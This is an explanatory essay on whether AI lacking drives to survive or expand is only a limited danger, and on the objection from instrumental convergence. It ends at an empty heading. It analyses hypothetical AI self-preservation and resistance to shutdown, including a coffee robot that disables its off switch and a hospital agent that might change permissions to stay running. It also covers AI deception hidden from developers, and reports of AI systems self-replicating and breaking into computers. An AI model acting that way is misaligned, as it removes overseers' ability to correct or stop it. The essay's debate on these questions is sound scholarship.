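# Whether AI without drives to survive or expand is a limited danger, and the objection from instrumental convergence

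## What goals, drives and instrumental goals are

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous without anyone misusing it, if its makers never gave it a drive to survive, spread or dominate. Some argue that a machine with no self-interested goals will not act against people. Others argue that having any goal may be enough to make a machine dangerous, since it will usually fail to achieve that goal if it is switched off or short of resources.

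Both positions appeared in a public online exchange in 2019. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with an urge to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied, in the thread reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee could still have reason to disable a person who might switch it off. Steve Omohundro had been making the same point for years about a chess machine. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if the machine's goal is to play good chess, and it cannot play while it is off, then it should try to stay on.

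Zador and LeCun argue that an AI without a built-in wish to survive, expand or harm people is only a limited danger. This may be called the no-drive argument. Russell and Omohundro rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

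There is no standard definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. From the recurring features, they drew their own definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The two sides of the dispute use much the same idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will want to take over, defines intelligence in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) as the ability to find new means to a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the danger is real, uses the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Intelligence here therefore means skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are.

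Some definitions of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's list tie it to survival. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, for example, defined it as the abilities a person needs for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". That fits people well enough, but applying it to machines would assume that intelligence and survival go together, which is the point in dispute.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as when someone listens to music simply because they enjoy it. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as when the same person works an extra shift to pay for a concert ticket. If the concert is cancelled, they lose that reason to work the shift but still enjoy music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends.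 The philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and so stops buying cigarettes. But an agent can have an instrumental reason to do something and still not do it. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* also points out that one ought not to take the means to an end if they would be wicked or crazy.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People often value their own survival for its own sake, as Bostrom notes, but a designer could build an artificial agent that does not. That agent might still have an instrumental reason to keep running, if running longer would let it do more to achieve its final goal.

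Goals also differ in whether they can be completed. The goal of posting a letter is complete once the letter is in the box, but the goal of calculating the digits of pi is open-ended because there are always more digits to calculate.

### Three meanings of "drive"

In an animal, a drive is a standing motive that natural selection has built in. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen contrasts a river, which does nothing about a drought, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he writes that evolution gave animals internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Animals have many such motives, which often conflict. A hungry person eats freely but, once less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. No-drive authors infer that machines,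 which did not evolve, will lack such motives.

People also use "drive" for a final goal that a designer gives to a machine. LeCun seems to have had this in mind when he told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives, and listed hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. A machine could have such a drive without evolving, because a programmer could write a reward for staying switched on directly into its objective. If a machine's built-in final goal is to survive, copy itself, or gain resources or control, that goal may be called a self-expansion drive.

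In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) uses "drive" in a different sense. He begins with a system that has some ordinary goal and observes that most goals require physical and computing resources. The system will therefore develop subgoals of protecting itself, acquiring resources, using them efficiently and improving its own design. These are instrumental goals that nobody has to build in, and he calls them drives because they appear in so many different systems. He describes them as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

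Bostrom accepts Omohundro's idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His objection matters because the two sides can misunderstand each other by using the word in different senses. LeCun could be right that no engineer will install a survival instinct even if Omohundro is also right that a chess machine will have reason to protect itself. "Drive" on its own is best reserved for a standing motive built into a system, with Omohundro's name attached wherever his sense is meant.

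In the 2019 exchange, LeCun addressed the substance of Omohundro's claim by maintaining that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. This is a claim about the strength of a tendency, so tests on real systems can provide evidence about it that definitions cannot.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

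Part of the support for the thesis comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom does not think the thesis depends on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. And if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan very well yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

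Both sides of the dispute rely on this separation. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. In Pinker's words, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." They conclude that a very intelligent machine need not want to rule anybody. The same premise also implies that a very intelligent machine need not care about anybody, which is what worries Bostrom. The two conclusions are compatible, and the thesis alone cannot settle whether we should be reassured or alarmed, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will produce.

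The strength of the orthogonality thesis depends on how one reads "could". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples count against the strong version but not the weak one, which is all the dispute about drives requires.

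A few authors reject the separation of intelligence from goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. Heylighen defends the no-drive argument but denies that orthogonality applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values along with knowledge. In his view, a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will not propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes such a plan a plausible continuation. His reassurance therefore depends on machines having learned decent values, whereas Zador and LeCun's depends on machines having no ambitions.

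Pinker's *We're told to fear robots*, an essay in Popular Science, repeats that goals lie outside intelligence, but also says that weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends are part of intelligence. A defender of orthogonality can accept this, because an agent can understand what someone intends without wanting to help them, as a con artist may with a victim.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, and sometimes would, but that it would rarely or never change them as a result, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine that values only paperclips would decide whether to value ecosystems instead by considering how many paperclips it would lose. Häggström makes an exception for certain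 strategic situations. For example, a more powerful agent that could read the machine's code might promise to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for its help with ecosystems. Switching goals could then be the best way to get paperclips.

### Rewards, expected value and Markov decision processes

The mathematical versions of the objection describe goals with numbers. A reward is a number that scores a situation, and better situations get higher scores. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts a system so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely.

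The goal of a finished system can differ from the reward used in training. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent whose trainers wanted it to open chests with keys. It came to treat collecting keys as a goal too, and where there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Such a system is misaligned, meaning it has goals or behaves in ways that its makers did not intend.

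Few actions have certain results, so an agent needs some way to compare gambles. The usual way is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivery cart can take a steep ramp or a longer corridor. The ramp is quicker, and an early delivery scores 10, but the cart gets stuck 20% of the time and then scores nothing. The corridor works 95% of the time, and the later delivery scores 9.

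- Ramp: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8
- Corridor: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.55

A cart that maximises expected value takes the corridor.

A Markov decision process extends this to a chain of choices. It has a set of states (the ways things can stand), a set of actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and not on how the agent got there. Most versions also include a discount factor, written γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

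V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s) is the reward for state s. When chance affects the route, V is the expected value of that sum. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

In this scheme, the cart's states are "at the depot", "in the corridor", "delivered" and "stuck", and only "delivered" carries a reward. The corridor takes one more step than the ramp, so with γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 by the ramp is worth 9 by the corridor. The cart avoids the ramp because a stuck cart delivers nothing, and nothing in the model resembles a fear of getting stuck. Russell's coffee robot is also a Markov decision process, with a person at the off switch in place of the ramp.

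The model does assume evaluative capacity, the ability to rank outcomes as better or worse and to choose by that ranking. An author who argues that AI has no drives can accept that a machine has this ability without accepting that it has a drive to expand itself. Real AI systems, however, may not rank outcomes as consistently as the model requires. Heylighen argues that nobody could write down a complete scoring rule for realistic situations, and that neither animals nor language models work by maximising a single score.

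### Models that answer and agents that act

A language model by itself produces text. Someone types a question, the model computes a likely continuation, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Heylighen stresses that nothing happens in the model between inputs.

An agent here is a system that chooses actions over several steps to bring about a result. Engineers can make one by putting a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. That a model is idle between inputs is much less reassuring in this setup, because the loop keeps supplying new inputs without waiting for a person.

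In 2026 agents write and test software, search the web and operate other programs, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still do worse than people at open-ended research.

The length of a task matters to the dispute. A model that gives one answer and stops has little left to protect after answering. An agent halfway through a day's work may be unable to finish if it loses access to a file, runs out of computing time or is ordered to stop.

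## The argument that AI without drives of its own is a limited danger

Defenders of the no-drive argument start from an explanation of why animals struggle to survive and to dominate one another, and then deny that the explanation carries over to machines. Few of them spell out every step, but the parts fit together like this:

1. Intelligence gives an agent the means to its goals and does not give it the goals.
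2. The motives that make people and other animals try to survive and dominate come from natural selection.
3. Natural selection does not produce AI. Engineers do, and they have no reason to install such motives.
4. An AI will turn on people of its own accord only if it has a self-expansion drive or a wish to harm them, and can evaluate outcomes by that motive.
5. Therefore an AI without such a motive is only a limited danger.

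The first premise is that intelligence is separate from goals, which Bostrom also accepts. Authors who make the no-drive argument write mostly about evolution. They often leave the fourth premise unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. Someone could agree that evolution gave animals their ambitions and that nobody will give them to a machine, yet still think a machine might harm people for some other reason.

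The third premise also does not follow from the second alone. Natural selection gave animals a wish to survive, but that does not rule out another source for such a wish in a machine. The philosopher Maarten Boudry fills this gap in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* by arguing that the wish can come only from a programmer who writes it in or from thousands of generations of blind selection. His evidence is that decades of selecting chess computers for strength have not made them harder to control.

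### What "limited" concedes

Zador and LeCun expect AI to do a lot of harm. In Scientific American they write that people will almost certainly turn it into a weapon, that it may fail in systems that lives depend on, and that it could widen inequality. They cite a forecast that 47 percent of US jobs may eventually disappear. At worst, they think, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but humans would command them.

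Pinker grants that a malevolent person could release a battalion of destructive robots, though such a plot would need a rare mix of malice, technical brilliance and loyal accomplices. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, warns against giving today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because they are erratic and can imitate human deceit. The argument therefore limits the sources of harm more than its scale, since a war fought with autonomous weapons could kill far more people than one disobedient machine.

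The conclusion has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, there is no danger of an AI taking control from people unless it has a drive to expand or a wish to harm them. On the weak reading, an AI without those motives is merely less dangerous than one with them. The weak reading is hard to dispute, since an AI that values its own survival has a reason to resist its operators that other AIs lack. The strong reading is true only if an AI could have no other reason to resist.

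Zador and LeCun say flatly that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, but later they write only that people are unlikely to end up under machine rule by accident. Boudry and a fellow philosopher, Simon Friederich, are more careful. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that competition between companies will not by itself breed selfish AI, but they warn readers not to conclude that the risks are negligible.

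### Motives inherited from evolution

Pinker thinks that people who fear a robot takeover are generalising from humans, and mostly from men. In his 2015 essay, he attributes the behaviour of despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few people who predict doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

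Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, says the mistake is to confuse beliefs with desires. Alan Turing's work on computation explains how a machine can reason, and Norbert Wiener's work on feedback explains how a machine can pursue something. The two occur together in people because a competitive process produced the brain that reasons, but an engineer can build a machine that reasons without making it competitive.

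Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. They ask what people descended from elephants or orangutans would believe about intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males of the same species fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete for access to females. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

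The comparison does show that an animal can be intelligent without pursuing rank, but not that it can be intelligent without trying to survive, because a female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a fire. Boudry, who borrows Pinker's joke that women are an advanced intelligence without the conquering streak, adds in a footnote that women too have an instinct for self-preservation. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that every intelligence known before computers evolved under conditions in which survival came before everything else. Only machines, therefore, can provide an example of an intelligence that is indifferent to its own survival.

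The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins bases the argument on brain anatomy. He distinguishes the older parts of the brain, where he places emotions and drives, from the neocortex, which makes up about three quarters of the human brain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. On his theory, the neocortex contains some 150,000 small columns, each of which builds its own models of objects, and the columns vote on what object is present. These models let a person predict how the cap of an unfamiliar water bottle should come off. On this view, engineers could copy this arrangement and leave out the older parts of the brain.

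The writer Calum Chace, reviewing Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*, quotes him as having "no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine". Hawkins points out that people turn off every night when they sleep. He thinks machines will not mind being scrapped unless someone deliberately gives them fears like ours. Chace objects that an intelligent machine with no goals would be rather pointless, and that any goal creates instrumental goals.

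Hawkins's definition gives him part of an answer, because a model of the world, like a map, has no goals. But he also says that the brain uses its model for behaviour and planning, and planning requires a goal. An engineer who wants an artificial neocortex to do a job will have to give it a goal, and we cannot determine from anatomy what follows from that goal.

Hawkins makes an exception for machines that can copy themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* says that computers could threaten humanity's existence only if they learned to replicate without human help and kept getting better at it. Both positions are consistent with the second premise. If natural selection is what makes creatures selfish, a machine that isn't subject to it won't become selfish in that way, but one that reproduces might.

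### Whether AI is already evolving

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, agrees that natural selection makes creatures selfish, but he disputes that AI escapes it. The biologist Richard Lewontin set three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three, because systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and the successful ones spread.

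He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so built into an organisation's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The organisation is more likely to drop the first. He argues that choices like this, repeated over many generations, will favour systems that preserve themselves, deceive people and gain influence, even if nobody intends it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly because a dog that bites people may not be allowed to breed. Wild animals are selfish because they evolved by blind selection, in which no one chooses which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows that AI fits the broad definition of natural selection, but then draws a conclusion that follows only from blind selection.

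They propose domestication as a better comparison than wild evolution. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats, most of which choose their own mates, only partly qualify. AI fully qualifies because developers create each new model, so GPT-5 is not the offspring of a GPT-4 that competed in the wild. Developers also borrow from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, with some idea of what each change will do, whereas wild lineages change mostly by small accidents.

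Hendrycks could reply that companies in a race do not select for the traits they would choose without competitive pressure. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation, where safety improved amid fierce competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished failure. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security lapses at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline. They think nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to its critics' predictions.

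These cases show that competition need not erode safety. But a plane crash is hard to overlook, and engineers understand what keeps a plane's wings attached. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI could go wrong in more ways than a regulator can list in advance, and that its makers do not understand its inner workings. They say that breeders before modern genetics were just as ignorant and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

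Boudry and Friederich say outright that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. In such cases, the third premise depends on what the breeders want. Someone might even want machines that fight for their lives. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots battle for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. They agree that such a contest could produce machines that aggressively resist being switched off.

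The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Their 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to Boudry, their main objection is that farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, which don't affect whether people can control a cow or a field, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. People control animals largely because people have more of that ability.

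Boudry gives the example of chess computers, which far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. But in their joint paper, he and Friederich say that a chess program lacks "situational awareness", meaning that it has no conception of what it is, how its makers trained it or how it affects the world. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have it. Chess computers are therefore poor evidence about how easy those systems would be to control.

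Müller and his co-authors also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. The company that built it may select for docility, but a platform that modifies it may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and nobody would call that blind selection. He attributes the resulting harms to human intentions, as with the harm from cigarettes. That is a fair account of who is to blame, but if a criminal keeps whichever programs are hardest to remove, he will end up with programs that resist removal, and the third premise will be false of them.

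In a later exchange, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts this and observes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. Unlike a dog, however, an AI system might work out what its developers are looking for.

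Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI with situational awareness might realise that its makers will weed out selfishness, and hide it. They reply that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This answers Hendrycks, but it does not cover an AI that hides an unselfish goal its makers would remove, such as collecting keys in Thorstad's example.

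Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Elsewhere he reassures readers that AI companies retrain models that deceive, which selects against deception. But companies can act only on the deception they notice, so retraining favours models that deceive undetected as well as honest ones.

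Both sides agree that the third premise would fail if AI systems began to copy themselves, with variations, outside human control. Something like this has already happened in Tierra, a closed digital world where programs compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites and deception appeared without anyone designing them. Müller and his co-authors think current methods are moving gradually in that direction, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites AI agents and tests the new versions. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

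In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. They say this copying could allow uncontrolled evolution but has not yet resulted from it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want absolute human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance, because nobody has set a measurable threshold between the two.

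Domestic animals sometimes return to the wild, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, concludes that domestication "is not always a one-way process". Boudry expects some AI system to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Even if a system does go feral, he expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and his co-authors are more pessimistic about such a race because they think imperfect control would select for systems that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

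For now the domestication reply mostly holds, since people still decide which models to train and release. But it answers only a worry about natural selection. Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* describes current systems as products of selection for task performance, not for survival. A developer who selects for finished tasks will also tend to favour whatever helps a system finish them, which may include staying switched on.

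### What it means to evaluate an outcome

Under the fourth premise, an AI must evaluate outcomes before it can turn on anyone, and "evaluate" can mean two things. An agent may rank the outcomes of a task, as the delivery cart ranked early and late deliveries. Or it may count its own survival as a good outcome whatever the task. Boudry makes a similar distinction between two meanings of "goal", which he calls the crux of the whole debate. He says evolved creatures have lasting drives, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, while programs have narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self.

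The premise is nearly trivial if "evaluating" means valuing one's own continuation, because an agent with that value already has most of what a self-expansion drive requires. "Evaluating" could instead mean ranking the outcomes of a task, which every useful agent does. It is still disputed whether such a ranking could bring an agent into conflict with people if it has no self-expansion drive.

Pinker explains purpose as control guided by the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. In that sense, a thermostat set to 20°C has a purpose, since it turns the heating on when the room is at 17°C. But it barely evaluates anything, because it measures only temperature and does not make predictions or compare plans. If someone unplugs it, the room gets colder and the thermostat does nothing in response.

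A chess engine compares many positions and picks the move that leads to the best of them. Boudry observes that no engine resists a shutdown when it is about to deliver checkmate, and explains this by the narrowness of its goal, which covers one game or even one move. Another explanation is that the engine represents only positions on the board and can choose only among legal moves, none of which can prevent a shutdown, however highly it scores a win. Its lack of resistance therefore does not show whether it lacks a drive to survive or only lacks knowledge of the world outside the game and any way to act there. Omohundro's chess machine has both the knowledge and the means.

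Suppose an agent has a week to move a hospital's records to a new database. It schedules the copying, reserves computing time and keeps backups in case a step fails. On Wednesday it reads that an administrator will close its account that night. Nobody has given the agent a wish to survive, but it prefers a complete transfer to a partial one, and its plan requires it to be running on Thursday.

The agent could work faster, leave notes for a successor, ask the administrator to wait, or change the permissions so that the account stays open. Its preference for a complete transfer could favour any of these, depending on which seems most likely to work and on its other preferences, such as obeying the administrator. If a second agent were ready to finish the job equally well, the first would lose its reason to stay on, unless it also valued its own survival.

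This is the objection from instrumental convergence, which Russell put to LeCun and Zador using his coffee robot example. It targets the fourth premise. Someone who raises it can grant that evolution gave animals their drives and that engineers will leave them out of AI, but still deny that an AI needs such a drive to have a reason to act against people.

Pinker acknowledges that an AI could do harm without wanting power. For example, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town. He thinks such scenarios are self-refuting because they depend on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He adds that an AI that did want power would still need people to build its processors and robots. These replies rely on human prudence and machine weakness, so they would apply just as well to an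 AI with a drive to dominate. Pinker also made them when he could call progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and count on plenty of time for correction, but the agents of 2026 leave less time than he expected.

Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Boudry takes it up in an essay he wrote alone, which appears on his own site as *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*. HAL 9000 is the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The sole authorship matters because Boudry writes in *The Selfish Machine* that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

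In the HAL essay, Boudry calls the objection "too clever by half" and says it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he adds that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He thinks designers should give machines only goals that end on command, and he attributes chatbots' apparent self-preservation in tests to role-play.

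Boudry's charge of ambiguity would be fair against anyone who assumed that a machine with a goal must value its life as an animal does. The agent moving hospital records doesn't need to. Its goal also fits neither of Boudry's two kinds very well, because it lasts for days and involves backups, budgets and an administrator's decisions, yet the agent has no more sense of self than a chess engine.

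## How an ordinary task can give a reason to survive and gather resources

The hospital agent had a reason to stay switched on, and Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason of this kind. But such a reason can be weak, or other reasons can outweigh it. How strong it is depends on the goal and the circumstances, and simple arithmetic can show this for Russell's coffee robot.

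### From a goal to a reason to stay on

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects any sufficiently powerful system with a goal to behave like his chess machine, whether its makers used neural networks or theorem provers. In the version Omohundro published in 2013, the argument runs like this:

1. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.
2. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games.
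3. It therefore ranks futures in which someone unplugs it very low, and prefers actions that make them less likely.
4. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, stopping the roboticist permanently makes those futures less likely still.
5. Nothing in its goal counts against murder.

The first three steps give the robot a reason to stay plugged in. The last two explain why it might kill, but they leave out the risk and trouble of attacking someone. A robot whose only goal is to play chess would do better to hide the power cable than to attack someone, if hiding it worked equally well.

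Omohundro applies the same reasoning to other threats. The robot should store its data in several places, guard against intruders and perhaps copy itself, since losing one copy of many matters less. It should also protect its goal. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. But he allows that a system facing destruction might accept new goals if they kept part of the old ones.

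Bostrom's version is more general and more cautious. It covers any final goal that extends into the future, but he claims only that agents with such goals would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also thinks survival may matter less to software than to people, because a program that can make exact duplicates of itself need not care which copy keeps running. It would care more that some agent with its goal carries on.

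Both arguments are easiest to apply to an agent that ranks outcomes consistently. Omohundro expects advanced AI to do this because of a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximised expected value. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without getting anywhere they like better. He thinks an AI that can rewrite itself will remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probability loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. But even with some inconsistent preferences, the hospital agent would have a reason to stay on if it preferred a complete transfer to a partial one and acted on that preference.

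Omohundro told his audience that his argument applied to every system they had discussed at the conference, but only once those systems had become powerful enough through learning and self-improvement. It therefore does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which represents only the board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, mistakenly takes the argument to be about the kind of AI that already exists.

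### The coffee robot in numbers

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave an example in which a person has some chance, "however small", of switching off a robot, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He said that the best policy necessarily includes pressing the button, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

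In his version, the robot loses nothing by disabling its off switch. Suppose instead that a delivered cup is worth 1, that there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers, and that the robot can disable the switch by giving up value equal to c cups.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- Disable the switch: 1 − c

The robot does better by disabling the switch if c is less than 0.05. If it would have to spill a tenth of the coffee to reach the switch, it should leave the switch alone. Russell's "however small" is right when c is zero, because any chance of a shutdown is then enough reason to disable the switch.

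*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the general form. Suppose that an action is worth U, a positive number, and that a person lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability p. Waiting for the person is then worth pU, while disabling the switch and acting at once is worth U. The robot should therefore disable the switch if it would lose less than the difference, (1 − p)U, by doing so, although the paper leaves any such loss out of its model. This calculation treats the person as a source of random failure. The answer can change if the robot is unsure what the person wants and takes a shutdown as evidence about it.

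Now make the goal open-ended. The robot has 1,000 cups to deliver, one after another, with the same 0.05 risk before each, and once someone switches it off it stays off. It delivers the first cup with probability 0.95, the second with probability 0.95², and so on. If it leaves the switch alone, the number of cups it can expect to deliver is

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19

If the robot disables the switch, it delivers all 1,000 cups. The risk before each cup hasn't changed, but a shutdown now also prevents every later delivery. A robot that discounts the future loses less from a shutdown. With γ at 0.9, each cup counts for a tenth less than the one before, so the series of 1,000 is worth only about 10 cups.

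| Task | Value if the robot leaves the switch alone | Value if it disables the switch | Most it should pay to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 cups | 19 | 1,000 | 981 |
| 1,000 cups, γ = 0.9 | 6.55 | 10 | 3.45 |

For the robot to disable its switch, five things have to be true:

- **It has a fixed goal.** The goal stays the same when someone reaches for the switch.
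- **It has a model of its own shutdown.** The robot can predict that a shutdown would stop the coffee from arriving.
- **It has a means of affecting the shutdown.** A robot bolted to a counter, with its switch in another room, can do nothing about it.
- **The cost is low enough.** This includes the risk of failure and whatever else the robot could have done with the time.
- **Nothing in the goal weighs against it.** A penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch would be enough to stop the one-cup robot, though not the robot with 1,000 cups to deliver.

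None of these five conditions is a drive. Two describe the goal, two describe what the robot knows and can do, and the fifth, what the robot would lose by resisting, depends partly on its surroundings. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to supply the knowledge and the means, since an agent that manages a long job works better if it knows when its account will close and can change its own settings. When all five conditions hold, the strong reading of the no-drive argument is false, because the robot has a reason to resist its operators without any wish to survive or to harm them.

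The argument also fails if any of the five is missing, and small changes can remove the incentive. Suppose the robot's goal is for the coffee to arrive, whoever brings it, and a second robot would finish the delivery 90% of the time. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, so disabling it is worthwhile only if doing so loses less than 0.005 in value. If the goal is for this particular robot to bring the coffee, the second robot doesn't reduce the incentive.

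*Fetch The Coffee!*, a reply to Russell's example, suggests that the example is persuasive because it conflates two kinds of machine. One is a specialised coffee carrier, something like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder. Killing a human would be just one of the actions available to it, and a death would be an industrial accident. The other is a general servant that understands English. It has to work out whose coffee to fetch, how much, and that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills or travel by way of Timbuktu. The post asks why a machine that gets all of this right would still count a delivery as a success if somebody died. A general servant might therefore have some safeguards without anyone having to add them.

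This is a good objection to the picture of a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people mean. For such a machine, the last of the five conditions might be the first to fail. But commenters on the post replied that the servant's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that it might serve the coffee perfectly while pursuing that goal in ways nobody wanted. One imagined it breeding creatures whose requests were easy to satisfy. The example is far-fetched, but the reply shows that good behaviour on one errand is weak evidence about the goal behind it.

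### The objections of 2019

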